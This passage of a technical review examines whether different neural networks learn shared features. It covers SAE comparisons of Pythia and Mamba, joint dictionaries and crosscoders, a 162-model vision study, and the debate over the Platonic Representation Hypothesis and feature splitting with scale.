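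They then tried to find suitable wiring without copying it. Their method finds pairs of units in the same layer with very similar activity, removes one of each pair, retrains the network and repeats. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its hidden patterns clearer. To score the networks, they altered one weight at a time and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score is the share of weights for which it did. Networks pruned by standard methods scored zero on a skull, a butterfly and an apple, even with the same number of weights left, while those pruned by the new method scored above zero on all three. The best depth differed by picture, and shallower or deeper networks did worse.

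The score is flawed because a weight that does almost nothing passes as easily as one that opens the mouth. Still, the retraining experiment indicates that part of the apparent effect of history came from the wiring that history produced.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training goal instead. They trained a second network to compress and rebuild the main network's hidden activity, and penalised the main network when the second network failed. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty pushes gradient descent towards them. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular hidden patterns than one trained normally. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley worked on both this study and the skull study.

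The penalty directly rewards something close to that outcome, so an arithmetic test is more informative. Small transformers learning division modulo 97 often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. With the penalty, transformers needed about a twelfth as many of their own training steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems, comparing medians over eight seeds. Both versions also used weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Without weight decay, the reduction was more than a hundredfold. Gradient descent can therefore reach more regular and useful representations without an open-ended search if something in the objective favours them.

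## Different architectures trained on similar data

High-low frequency detectors recur in image networks with different architectures, but those networks are all convolutional. Language models allow a harder test because two of their architectures handle earlier text in very different ways.

### Matching a Transformer with a Mamba

In a Transformer, components called attention heads carry information directly from any earlier token to the current one. Mamba, a more recent architecture, replaces attention heads with a fixed-size summary, called the state, which it updates as each token arrives. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia-160M, a 12-layer Transformer, with the 24-layer Mamba-130M. Both models were trained on the same text and split text into the same tokens, so the researchers could compare their activity token by token.

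They trained an SAE with 24,576 entries on the output of every layer in both models. They then ran the models on a million tokens and looked for the closest match to each Pythia entry among the entries from all of Mamba's layers:

$$\rho_i = \max_j\ \mathrm{corr}(v_i, w_j)$$

Here $v_i$ lists how strongly Pythia's entry $i$ responded to each token, and $w_j$ does the same for Mamba's entry $j$. With almost 590,000 candidates, some will correlate with $v_i$ by chance. To measure this, the team repeated the search with a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity. They also compared Pythia with a second Pythia trained from another seed, and with itself using a second set of SAEs.

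| What Pythia's entries were matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.806 |
| A Pythia trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| A random dictionary | Below 0.2 |

The randomness of the SAEs alone lowers the average by 0.19 from a perfect match. A new model seed lowers it by another 0.08, and the new architecture by only 0.04. The last figure may be slightly too small because Mamba has twice as many layers, which provided twice as many candidates for a match. Still, architecture seems to matter less here than the model seed, and much less than the randomness of the SAEs.

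More than 55% of Pythia's entries had a Mamba match with a correlation above 0.7, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. Matches also tended to be at the same relative depth, so an entry from layer 4 of 12 usually matched one from around layer 8 of 24. Single neurons matched far less well, with fewer than 15% reaching a correlation of 0.4.

For more than 60% of the entries, the match in Mamba was within 0.05 of the match in the second Pythia. The difference (Mamba minus Pythia) was between −0.23 and 0.07 for 90% of the entries, so when architecture noticeably affected the match, it usually made it worse.

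Many of the best matches are less impressive than their scores suggest. Wang and colleagues found that entries with a correlation near 1 typically respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. Both models receive each token's identity as input, so they don't have to learn much to detect it. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which SAEs found single-token entries even in Transformers with random weights. The random dictionary in the Mamba comparison doesn't control for this, but an untrained model would.

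More complex entries are a better test of what the models learned, but their scores are harder to interpret. One Pythia entry responded to certain kinds of intellectual works, while its closest match in Mamba, with a correlation of 0.36, responded to long words related to books, videos and events. These could be two versions of one feature that respond most strongly to different examples, or two different features. When the team had GPT-4o rate the complexity of entries from 1 to 4, the complex ones matched less well in both Mamba and the second Pythia. Below a correlation of about 0.2, most entries had no clear meaning.

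Wang and colleagues therefore couldn't identify any feature that only one architecture had. Such features may well exist, but a low correlation isn't enough to find them.

### The same algorithm with a delay

The team also compared a circuit. Language models are good at continuing patterns from earlier in the text. If a passage contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", a model will tend to predict "Lovelace" next. (For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token.) In Transformers, this ability comes mainly from two attention heads. At "Lovelace", the first head records that the previous token was "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, the second head attends to the position with that record and copies the token there. Researchers call this an induction circuit.

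Mamba has to do this with its state. In simplified form, each layer computes

$$c_i = \mathrm{conv}(x_i, x_{i-1}, x_{i-2}, x_{i-3}), \qquad h_i = F(c_i)\,h_{i-1} + G(c_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the layer's input at token $i$ and $h_i$ is the state. The convolution mixes the current token with the three before it. $F$ determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, and $G$ determines what it adds.

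Wang and colleagues traced the circuit with path patching. They ran the model on a version of the text with a different name, copied the signal from one internal path into the normal run, and measured how much the score of the correct answer dropped. Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the score by far the most. Layer 20 had a weaker effect, and the other layers hardly mattered. Within layer 17, the crucial token was the one after the pair, "was" in this example. The convolution combined "Ada" and "Lovelace" at that point and wrote them into the state, where the model could look them up later.

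A Transformer forms its record at the token "Lovelace", while Mamba forms its record one token later. The delay isn't necessary, since Mamba's convolution already has access to both words at "Lovelace". The researchers saw the same delay in a preliminary look at another task, but they don't know why it occurs.

They conclude that both architectures implement the same induction algorithm. But at this level of description, few other algorithms could solve the task, because any model that solves it has to store the fact that "Lovelace" followed "Ada" and retrieve it when "Ada" returns. Their finding fits weak universality. The comparison is also qualitative, as they acknowledge, so it gives no score to compare with the 0.681 for single entries.

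### Comparing the geometry of dictionaries

Two models could also arrange their features in similar ways. For example, the direction for "rage" might be close to the direction for "anger" in both. Lan and colleagues tested this by comparing the decoder directions of SAEs. All their models were Transformers, mostly different sizes or versions from the same family, so their architectures differed much less than those of Pythia and Mamba.

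They first paired each entry in one dictionary with the entry in the other whose activity correlated most with its own. They removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and the like, and kept only pairs whose entries shared at least one keyword among their five most activating tokens. When several entries had the same partner, they removed those pairs too. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

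Two scores measure similarity across the surviving pairs. The first, SVCCA, reduces each set of directions to its main axes, finds the weighted sums of axes that correlate best between the two sets, and averages those correlations. The second is RSA, applied here to distances between features rather than between images. SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195 between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, two of Google's open models. Shuffling the pairs reduced both scores to below 0.01.

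SVCCA ignores stretching and RSA doesn't, so the gap between the SVCCA score of 0.70 and the RSA score of 0.195 may mean that the two arrangements are similar only after a good deal of stretching. Alternatively, most directions in such a large space may be almost equally far apart, in which case small errors would change the order of the distances and lower the RSA score.

Groups of related features also often had high scores. In two Pythia models, 24 features related to emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. Features related to countries had less consistent results, passing the shuffle test in Pythia but narrowly failing it in a pair of Gemma models ($p=0.07$).

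These results show that features that already match also have similar relations to each other. They provide little evidence about the other 80%, because the shuffles used only pairs that had passed the filters. The filters can also change the result a lot. For one pair of Pythia layers, removing the shared partners raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35.

Low scores are just as hard to interpret, because the features an SAE learns depend on its random seed. When Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs from different seeds on each layer of Pythia-70m, the average SVCCA between SAEs for the same layer was only 0.376. They trained these SAEs on far less text than the public SAEs they used elsewhere, and better SAEs would probably agree more.

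A control experiment compared SAEs from the normal Pythia-70m with SAEs from a copy with random weights. Similarity was very low, and only about 1% of pairs passed the filters. This is some evidence that the method detects more than the statistics of the text. However, other comparisons using SAEs trained for the study also kept only 2% to 4% of pairs, so the 1% is less striking than it looks next to the usual 20%.

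### Does joint training find shared features or impose them?

Dictionaries trained separately differ partly by chance, which makes them harder to match afterward. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (*Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) avoid this problem by training one dictionary for several models at once. They used three image networks with different training goals: DINOv2, trained without labels; SigLIP, trained to match images with text; and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet images.

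Each model $i$ has its own encoder $E_i$ and decoder $D_i$, but they all share one list of coefficients. At each training step, the program picks one model at random, encodes its activity $A_i$, and tries to reconstruct the activity of all three models from the result. It minimises

$$L = \sum_j \|A_j - E_i(A_i)\,D_j\|_F$$

An entry therefore lowers the loss most if it helps to reconstruct every model, whichever one supplied the coefficients.

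This can make two different features look like one. Suppose network 1 has a dog detector but no fur detector, network 2 has the reverse, and the two detectors' activities have a correlation of 0.8. The dog detector's activity then predicts $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of the variance in the fur detector's. A single entry could read the dog detector in network 1 and the fur detector in network 2. Whichever network it reads, it would reconstruct that network's detector perfectly and the other's fairly well. Separate entries for dogs and fur would do no better and would use two of the limited number of active entries. Training would therefore favour the merged entry, and we might report a universal feature even though the networks share neither detector.

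Thasarathan and colleagues say that the method "imposes concept alignment", and they count this as an advantage over matching features afterwards. It is an advantage for translating between models, but it also means that we can't take a shared entry as proof of a shared feature when testing universality.

Some of their findings suggest that the method doesn't impose all of the sharing it finds. DINOv2 had features of its own, so the loss doesn't force every entry to be shared. The more universal entries also tended to be more important for reconstructing the models' activity, though the training objective would encourage this pattern anyway because it favors entries that are useful for reconstructing all three models. The joint dictionary also contained shared features that were missing from separately trained SAEs. These could be artifacts of joint training, but separate SAEs can differ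 in which features they recover even when trained on the same model, so a feature's absence from them is only weak evidence that it is an artifact.

A more useful check is to generate, for each model, an image that activates the same entry as strongly as possible. For the merged entry, one image would show a dog and another might show a patch of fur. The team made such images for entries that seem to represent curves, animal haunches and faces in crowds. It would help to know what fraction of entries pass this check. One could also add a network trained without pictures of animals. If that network still appeared to share the haunch entry, the method would be creating the match.

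Crosscoders are a related type of joint dictionary. A crosscoder reads the activity of two models together and reconstructs both. An entry can therefore describe just one of the models, and researchers have used the method mainly to look for differences. They first used it to compare a model before and after further training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends this to models from different developers. It compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activity vectors from the models' middle layers. The researchers first had to align the models' tokens, which the Pythia–Mamba comparison didn't require. They also trained a variant with entries dedicated to individual models.

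Crosscoders can also list one feature as two, the opposite of the mistake in the dog and fur example. Wang and colleagues warn that this may happen when two models represent the same broad theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it, so that each entry appears specific to one model. The 2026 work partly addresses this with steering. Where an entry seemed relevant to a difference in behaviour, the researchers added its direction to the model's activity and checked whether the behaviour changed. This shows that the feature affects the model that has it, but not that the other model lacks it. Because the four models differ in training data as well as architecture, even a real difference between them couldn't be attributed to architecture alone.

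### What 162 vision models have in common

*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* describes each model by which images it treats as similar, because matching thousands of SAE entries across many models would be slow and noisy. The study covers 162 models: 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers, 9 MLP-Mixers (which use neither convolution nor attention) and 3 hybrids. Every model processed the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object.

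For each model, the team took the activity $z_i$ in the second-to-last layer for image $i$ and computed the similarity of every pair of images:

$$S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|z_i-z_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

They then looked for a table $W$ with 50 columns and no negative numbers for which $WW^\top$ was as close as possible to $S$. Each column is a dimension, and its entries give the weight of each image on that dimension. A column with high weights for pictures of food, for example, accounts for the model's tendency to treat those pictures as similar.

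To measure universality, the team paired the 50 dimensions of each model one to one with those of every other model. They scored each pair by the squared cosine between its two columns, corrected for chance with a permutation null, and averaged each dimension's scores over the other 161 models. These averages ranged from almost zero to 0.54. To estimate a ceiling, the team repeated the decomposition of the same model from different random starting points, which gave a median score of 0.84. The best dimensions therefore reached 64% of the ceiling. Because the model itself stayed the same, retraining it from a new seed would probably have given a lower ceiling, and the scores of the shared dimensions would have been closer to it.

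The average score was much lower, at 0.196. Untrained networks scored 0.047 against trained ones, just above the 0.030 for random noise. But they scored 0.223 against each other, so they agreed about as much as the trained networks did. Agreement alone is therefore not a sign of learning, because it can also come from passing the same images through networks with similar built-in structure. Training changes which dimensions the networks agree on.

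To find out what the dimensions represent, the team showed people the 64 images with the highest weights on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. Raters found no common property in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal, 80% grouped images by a shared concept, either alone or together with a visual property. The raters often disagreed about individual dimensions, but the overall trend doesn't depend on any single one. More universal dimensions also tended to be easier to predict from a text model's representation of the object names (a correlation of 0.62), but not from simple image statistics.

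Part of this result comes from the choice of layer. Near the input, raters labelled only 3% of dimensions as purely conceptual. The average score was also higher there, at 0.377, but scores at different depths aren't strictly comparable because the team calculated them separately. A decline towards the output would be consistent with Li and colleagues, who found better matches in the first layer of AlexNet. At every depth, the more universal dimensions were also easier to interpret.

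Models with more universal dimensions better predicted recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area important for recognising objects (the correlation across models was 0.74). Broad training could improve both universality and prediction without one causing the other, so comparing dimensions within each model is more informative. Within models, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted the neurons better than the other half. Variance is also less of a confound here than in Chen and Bonner's study, because a dimension's universality was almost unrelated to how much it contributed to the model's similarity table.

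### Do design choices matter?

The team concludes that no single design choice explains universality. Their main evidence is a series of comparisons that vary one factor and keep the others roughly constant:

| What varied | Models | Corrected $p$ | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 | 0.33 | $\omega^2 = 0.07$ |
| Narrow training task | 23 | Below 0.001 | $\omega^2 = 0.60$ |
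| Type of label-free training | 10 | 0.065 | $g = 1.76$ |
| Training with or without captions | 9 | 0.43 | $\omega^2 = 0.38$ |
| Standard or larger ImageNet | 12 | Above 0.99 | $g = -0.18$ |

Here $\omega^2$ estimates the share of variation between models that the factor explains, and $g$ is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group.

For architecture, the 95% confidence interval for $\omega^2$ runs from −0.02 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with no effect, but also with architecture explaining more than a quarter of the variation. The $p$-values are corrected for five comparisons, which guards against falsely claiming an effect but makes it too easy to claim there is none. Without the correction, $p$ is about 0.07 for architecture and about 0.013 for the type of label-free training. The estimated effects of that factor and of captions are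 large, but the samples are too small to establish that either effect is real.

The result for model size is much more certain. The correlation between parameter count and universality was 0.08 across all 162 models, and with that many models, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.23. A linear effect of size could explain at most about 5% of the variation.

Narrow tasks clearly matter. The team compared networks with the same architecture that had each learned one task from the same images, such as removing noise, estimating depth or classifying objects. The groups averaged between 0.05 and 0.12, while the median for the whole set was 0.22. Object and scene classification gave the highest scores, but even those were low, so the training images may also have limited the networks.

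Four more networks, identical except for their training images, show the same pattern. The two trained on varied objects scored 0.102 and 0.106, one trained on places scored 0.086, and one trained only on faces scored 0.056. The face network scored barely higher than the average untrained network, although it was trained on more than twice as many images as ImageNet contains. It may have excellent features for faces that photographs of objects can't reveal. By contrast, seven networks trained on different large collections of images and captions from the web had very similar scores. Broad datasets seem to be interchangeable with each other but not with narrow ones.

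The network that scored 0.106, about half the average for the whole set, was trained on ordinary ImageNet, so its training images can't explain the low score. It had an AlexNet-style architecture and was trained without labels. Unless this one network was unusual, at least one of those choices must have lowered its score.

This score can also miss the effect of architecture, because it averages each model's similarity to all the others. Suppose 80 convolutional networks and 80 transformers have a similarity of 0.4 within each type and 0 between types. Every network would score about 0.2, so the test would find no effect of architecture, even though each network had features in common only with others of its type.

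The real models aren't that divided. When the team recalculated the scores using only models with other architectures, the ranking stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.83. But the ranking could stay similar even if all the scores dropped. A more direct test would be to compare two convolutional networks with a transformer trained on the same images and task, and see whether the two resemble each other more than either resembles the transformer. The team has published the dimensions of all 162 models, so others could run this test without training anything new.

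## Growing networks: does scale bring features together?

Among the 162 vision models, parameter count had almost no relation to universality, just as a large V1 doesn't guarantee an orientation map. Yet scale is central to the best-known hypothesis about convergence. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks grow and learn from more data and tasks, they approach one shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from images, text or something else. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of a more fundamental reality.

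### Why larger networks might converge

Huh and colleagues proposed three causes of convergence. First, fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, so a network that must perform more tasks has fewer suitable representations available. This is Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, applied to general-purpose models. Second, a larger network can compute more functions, so it is more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if one exists. Third, deep networks tend to find simple solutions. Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size, which would keep large networks from using their extra capacity in idiosyncratic ways.

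The capacity argument assumes a single best representation, which Bosch and colleagues dispute. The simplicity argument also looks weaker after the experiment with the two skull networks, in which gradient descent found a tangled way to draw a picture even though a much tidier network could draw it.

Huh and colleagues also worked out an idealised case in which two networks converge completely. Suppose the world consists of separate events, and each event has exactly one image and one caption. A network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data and capacity, the similarity it assigns to observations $a$ and $b$ becomes

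$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur together and $c$ is a constant. If two events occur together eight times as often as chance predicts, an image network and a text network both assign them a similarity of $\log 8$ plus a constant. The networks agree because these probabilities depend only on the events.

Real images and captions don't correspond one to one. A photograph of an eclipse contains much that its caption leaves out, and a photograph can't easily convey a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the amount of shared information limits how similar two representations can become.

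Some of their evidence came from 78 vision models. The models that could solve more of the tasks in a standard benchmark had representations more similar to one another. This result is about competence rather than size, so it doesn't contradict the finding for the 162 models.

The more surprising evidence came from comparing vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and their captions to language models, and measured neighbour overlap. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. But the overlap reached only about 0.16, meaning that the two models shared on average about 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with major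 differences left to explain.

### Correcting for width and depth

A comparison like this can make scale look important when it isn't, because chance inflates CKA more in wide networks, and searching for the best pair of layers inflates scores more in deep ones. If both systems produce only random noise, their CKA over 1,024 items is about 0.16 with 200 units each and about 0.89 with 8,192 units each, roughly the range of widths in these models. The effect is smaller in real networks, because their activity varies along far fewer directions than they have units, but it still favours wide models.

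Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the test with their permutation null on 204 model pairs, pairing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models. They shuffled which caption went with which image and repeated the search over layers after each shuffle, so the correction covered both width and depth.

The correction lowered the correlation between the language models' ability and their linear CKA with the vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how closely one cloud of points can be rotated onto another, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. Comparisons between language models and video models showed the same pattern, at least when the video models were large.

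Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Some of the trend in CKA remained after the correction. A language model's ability accounted for about 74% of the variation in CKA before the correction and about 20% afterwards.

### How fine the agreement is

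The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items are the nearest 1%, and they may not be very near. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to as many as 15 million items, so that each model could find closer neighbours. For a photograph of a car, a vision model might find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. The overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62, so close agreement was possible even in a collection this large. When the team counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable.

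The link with ability also depended on the number of neighbours compared. In a collection of a million items, better language models still agreed with the vision model more than weaker ones did about the nearest 1% of items, but no longer about the ten nearest. The convergence that Huh and colleagues measured is therefore mostly agreement about broad categories.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop partly to a stricter test, since ten neighbours cover a shorter distance in a larger collection. That seems right, but models with a truly shared representation would also pass the stricter test, so the drop still counts against the stronger claim. As they increased a set of photographs and captions from 256 to 16,384 items, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the overlap in their baseline, between copies of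 one language model trained from different seeds, hardly changed.

The trend may also have levelled off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including many newer ones, and fitted a line to the models from the 2024 study. On reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, that line predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing their average. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the old trend partly continued. The newer language models levelled off against all four sizes of the vision model they tried, though bigger vision models might still raise the limit.

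### Relations and distances

Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA considers the whole arrangement of items and depends on the distances between them. You, Jang and colleagues tried to separate these two differences in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026). To compare whole arrangements without comparing distances, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Two models score highly if their trees link the same pairs of items, whatever the lengths of the links.

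After the same kind of correction, all 204 model pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size. Tree overlap and neighbour overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. You et al. concluded that relations between items converge both locally and globally.

They then tested distances by giving each shared link a weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X - \log d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

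where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are its lengths in the two models, after adjusting for overall scale. A smaller $\tau$ demands closer agreement. For neighbour overlap, 85.6% of the original score remained at $\tau=1$, 39.2% at 0.1 and 5.8% at 0.01. The tree scores fell slightly faster. As the requirement became stricter, the increase with model size flattened as well.

A 10% difference in length gives a weight of 0.39 at $\tau=0.1$, so the 39.2% suggests that the lengths of shared links often differ by around 10%. The distances match roughly, and even two good measurements of the same thing might not agree closely enough to score well at the strictest settings. The flattening trend is better evidence than the scores at those settings that distances converge less than relations do.

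The studies by Gröger and You both find that larger models increasingly match in which items they group together, but much less in the distances between items. The two studies differ on whether the match is only local, and Shi and colleagues' analysis favours Gröger on this point. Every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, because the tree must connect every item and that link is the shortest available. In the pairs Shi and colleagues studied, these links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared, so tree overlap is mostly another measure of shared nearest neighbours. The remaining links also matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but it is unclear whether their overlap grows with model size.

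### How the correction affects the trend

Shi and colleagues also question whether Gröger's correction is fair to CKA. Suppose the best-matching pair of layers scores 0.30, with a chance level of 0.05, and another pair scores 0.28, with a chance level of 0.25. The best pair's corrected score would be $(0.30-0.05)/(1-0.05)\approx0.26$ on its own. But if we search both pairs, the chance level becomes the best shuffled score, which is usually about 0.25, and the corrected score drops to $(0.30-0.25)/(1-0.25)\approx0.07$. So a single layer with a high chance level can hide a real match elsewhere in the model.

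The effect varies between families of language models. Here the trend is the rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score, averaged over the vision models:

| Language models | Parameters | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
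| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, the raw scores rose faster than the chance level, so the trend remained after the correction. When Shi and colleagues compared only middle layers or only last layers, the correction didn't reverse the trend in any family. Fixing the layers in advance seems a sensible compromise because it avoids the search that made a correction for depth necessary. However, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend.

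The trend also depends on how researchers prepare the data. Huh and colleagues cap extreme activity values before comparing models. With capping, CKA and neighbour overlap both rose with model size in the middle layers of BLOOMZ (trends of 0.70 and 0.84). When Shi and colleagues left out the capping and only scaled the activity vectors to equal length, both trends reversed, to −1.00 and −0.92. Global convergence is therefore still an open question, and the trend in neighbour overlap is less certain than it seemed after it survived Gröger's correction.

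### Features of a small model in a larger one

A score for a whole layer can't show what happens to a particular feature as models grow. The feature might persist, split into finer features, merge with others or disappear.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for features that a simple classifier could read from one or a few neurons in language models of different sizes. Some, such as parts of speech and compound words, seemed to be present even in small models. Features related to facts had their own neurons only in larger models. The paper also suggests that features might split as models grow. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting on the internet. But a small model may still have a feature without a dedicated neuron for it, because superposition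 could spread the feature over many neurons.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can help with that problem. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compared SAE dictionaries from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, language models with roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters. They repeatedly paired the two unmatched entries whose activity correlated most, until one dictionary had no entries left. They then used two similarity measures, SVCCA and RSA, to compare how the two models arrange the directions of the paired entries. SVCCA peaked at 0.73 and RSA at 0.22, both in the middle layers, while random pairings had an average SVCCA below 0.04. Early layers had an SVCCA of only about 0.35.

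Son and colleagues conclude that the models are most alike in their middle layers. But after the team removed entries for punctuation and the like, some of the highest activity correlations, which show whether paired entries respond to the same text, were between early layers and between late ones. These correlations are more relevant to whether a feature survives, because a feature can keep responding to the same text even if its direction has moved relative to the others. Early and late layers may match well because both models have to process and predict the same tokens.

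The comparison lacks a second 2-billion-parameter model trained from a different seed. Retraining Pythia at the same size lowered the match between SAE entries, so some of the mismatch in Gemma may have nothing to do with size. Google also trained both Gemma models to imitate a larger model's predictions, which could make them more alike than independently trained models.

Another test is whether a feature still works when transferred to another model. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) fitted simple maps between the activity of smaller and larger models from the same family. These maps could transfer whole SAEs and, in some cases, steering vectors that needed no further training. A steering vector changes a model's behaviour, so a successful transfer suggests that the feature has a similar effect in both models and doesn't just respond to similar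 text. In a case study of GPT-2, however, features related to meaning transferred differently from features related to text structure.

Larger models may also use more features that stay active over long stretches of text. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs that learn how long each dictionary entry tends to stay active. Across ten language models from three families, the typical duration rose with model size (rank correlation 0.927). Every dictionary had 16,384 entries, so larger dictionaries can't explain the trend. But a dictionary of that size may capture a smaller share of a larger model's features, and the features it captures may not be typical.

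Evidence for merging comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2025, its researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

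This finding suggests that growth can replace several language-specific features with one general feature, the reverse of splitting. It doesn't show that the two models share features with each other, because it concerns different inputs to one model. Someone who matched the two models' features one by one might find that the small model's French feature for smallness had no exact counterpart in the larger model, even though the larger model understood French better.

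### Larger dictionaries and larger models

Features can also split because researchers use a larger SAE dictionary on the same model. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared small and large dictionaries for the same activity. Some entries reappeared almost unchanged in the larger dictionary, while others each covered part of what a broader entry had covered. These narrower entries can't show that the model learned finer distinctions, since the model didn't change.

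Peng and colleagues predict that a large enough dictionary contains both a general feature and its special cases, and their tests on dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries supported this.

A larger dictionary might also spend its extra entries badly. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, considered features that vary continuously, such as the angle of an edge. An SAE could cover all the angles with a few entries or divide them ever more finely among hundreds. Suppose that $n$ entries leave an error proportional to $n^{-\beta}$ on such a feature, and that the $i$-th most common of the other features occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Training should put each extra entry where it reduces the error most. The gain from dividing the angles further is proportional to $n^{-(1+\beta)}$, and the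 gain from adding the $D$-th ordinary feature is proportional to $D^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$D \propto n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the continuous feature takes up a larger share of the dictionary as the dictionary grows. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, when the number of entries on the continuous feature grows tenfold, the number of ordinary features grows only about 5.4-fold. In one of the team's simulations, a dictionary with 100 million entries captured only 3 million features.

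It is unclear whether SAEs trained on real models behave this way. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial features that varied in strength as well as angle, extra entries for a feature soon stopped helping, so dividing it further had little benefit. The researchers think the problem may not arise in practice if features in real models also vary in both ways.

Dictionary size therefore complicates any comparison between a small and a large model. If the large model gets a larger dictionary, its features may seem to have split only because the dictionary had more room. If both dictionaries are the same size, a feature of the small model may seem to have vanished from the large one when it has only become too rare to get its own entry. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that dictionaries have to be very large to recover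 all the relevant features of a language model, and trained one with 16 million entries on GPT-4.

Researchers could separate the two effects by training dictionaries of several sizes on each model, with several seeds per size. If the capital-letters feature stayed whole in the small model even with the largest dictionary, but split in the large model with much smaller dictionaries, that would be good evidence that the larger model had learned the finer distinction.
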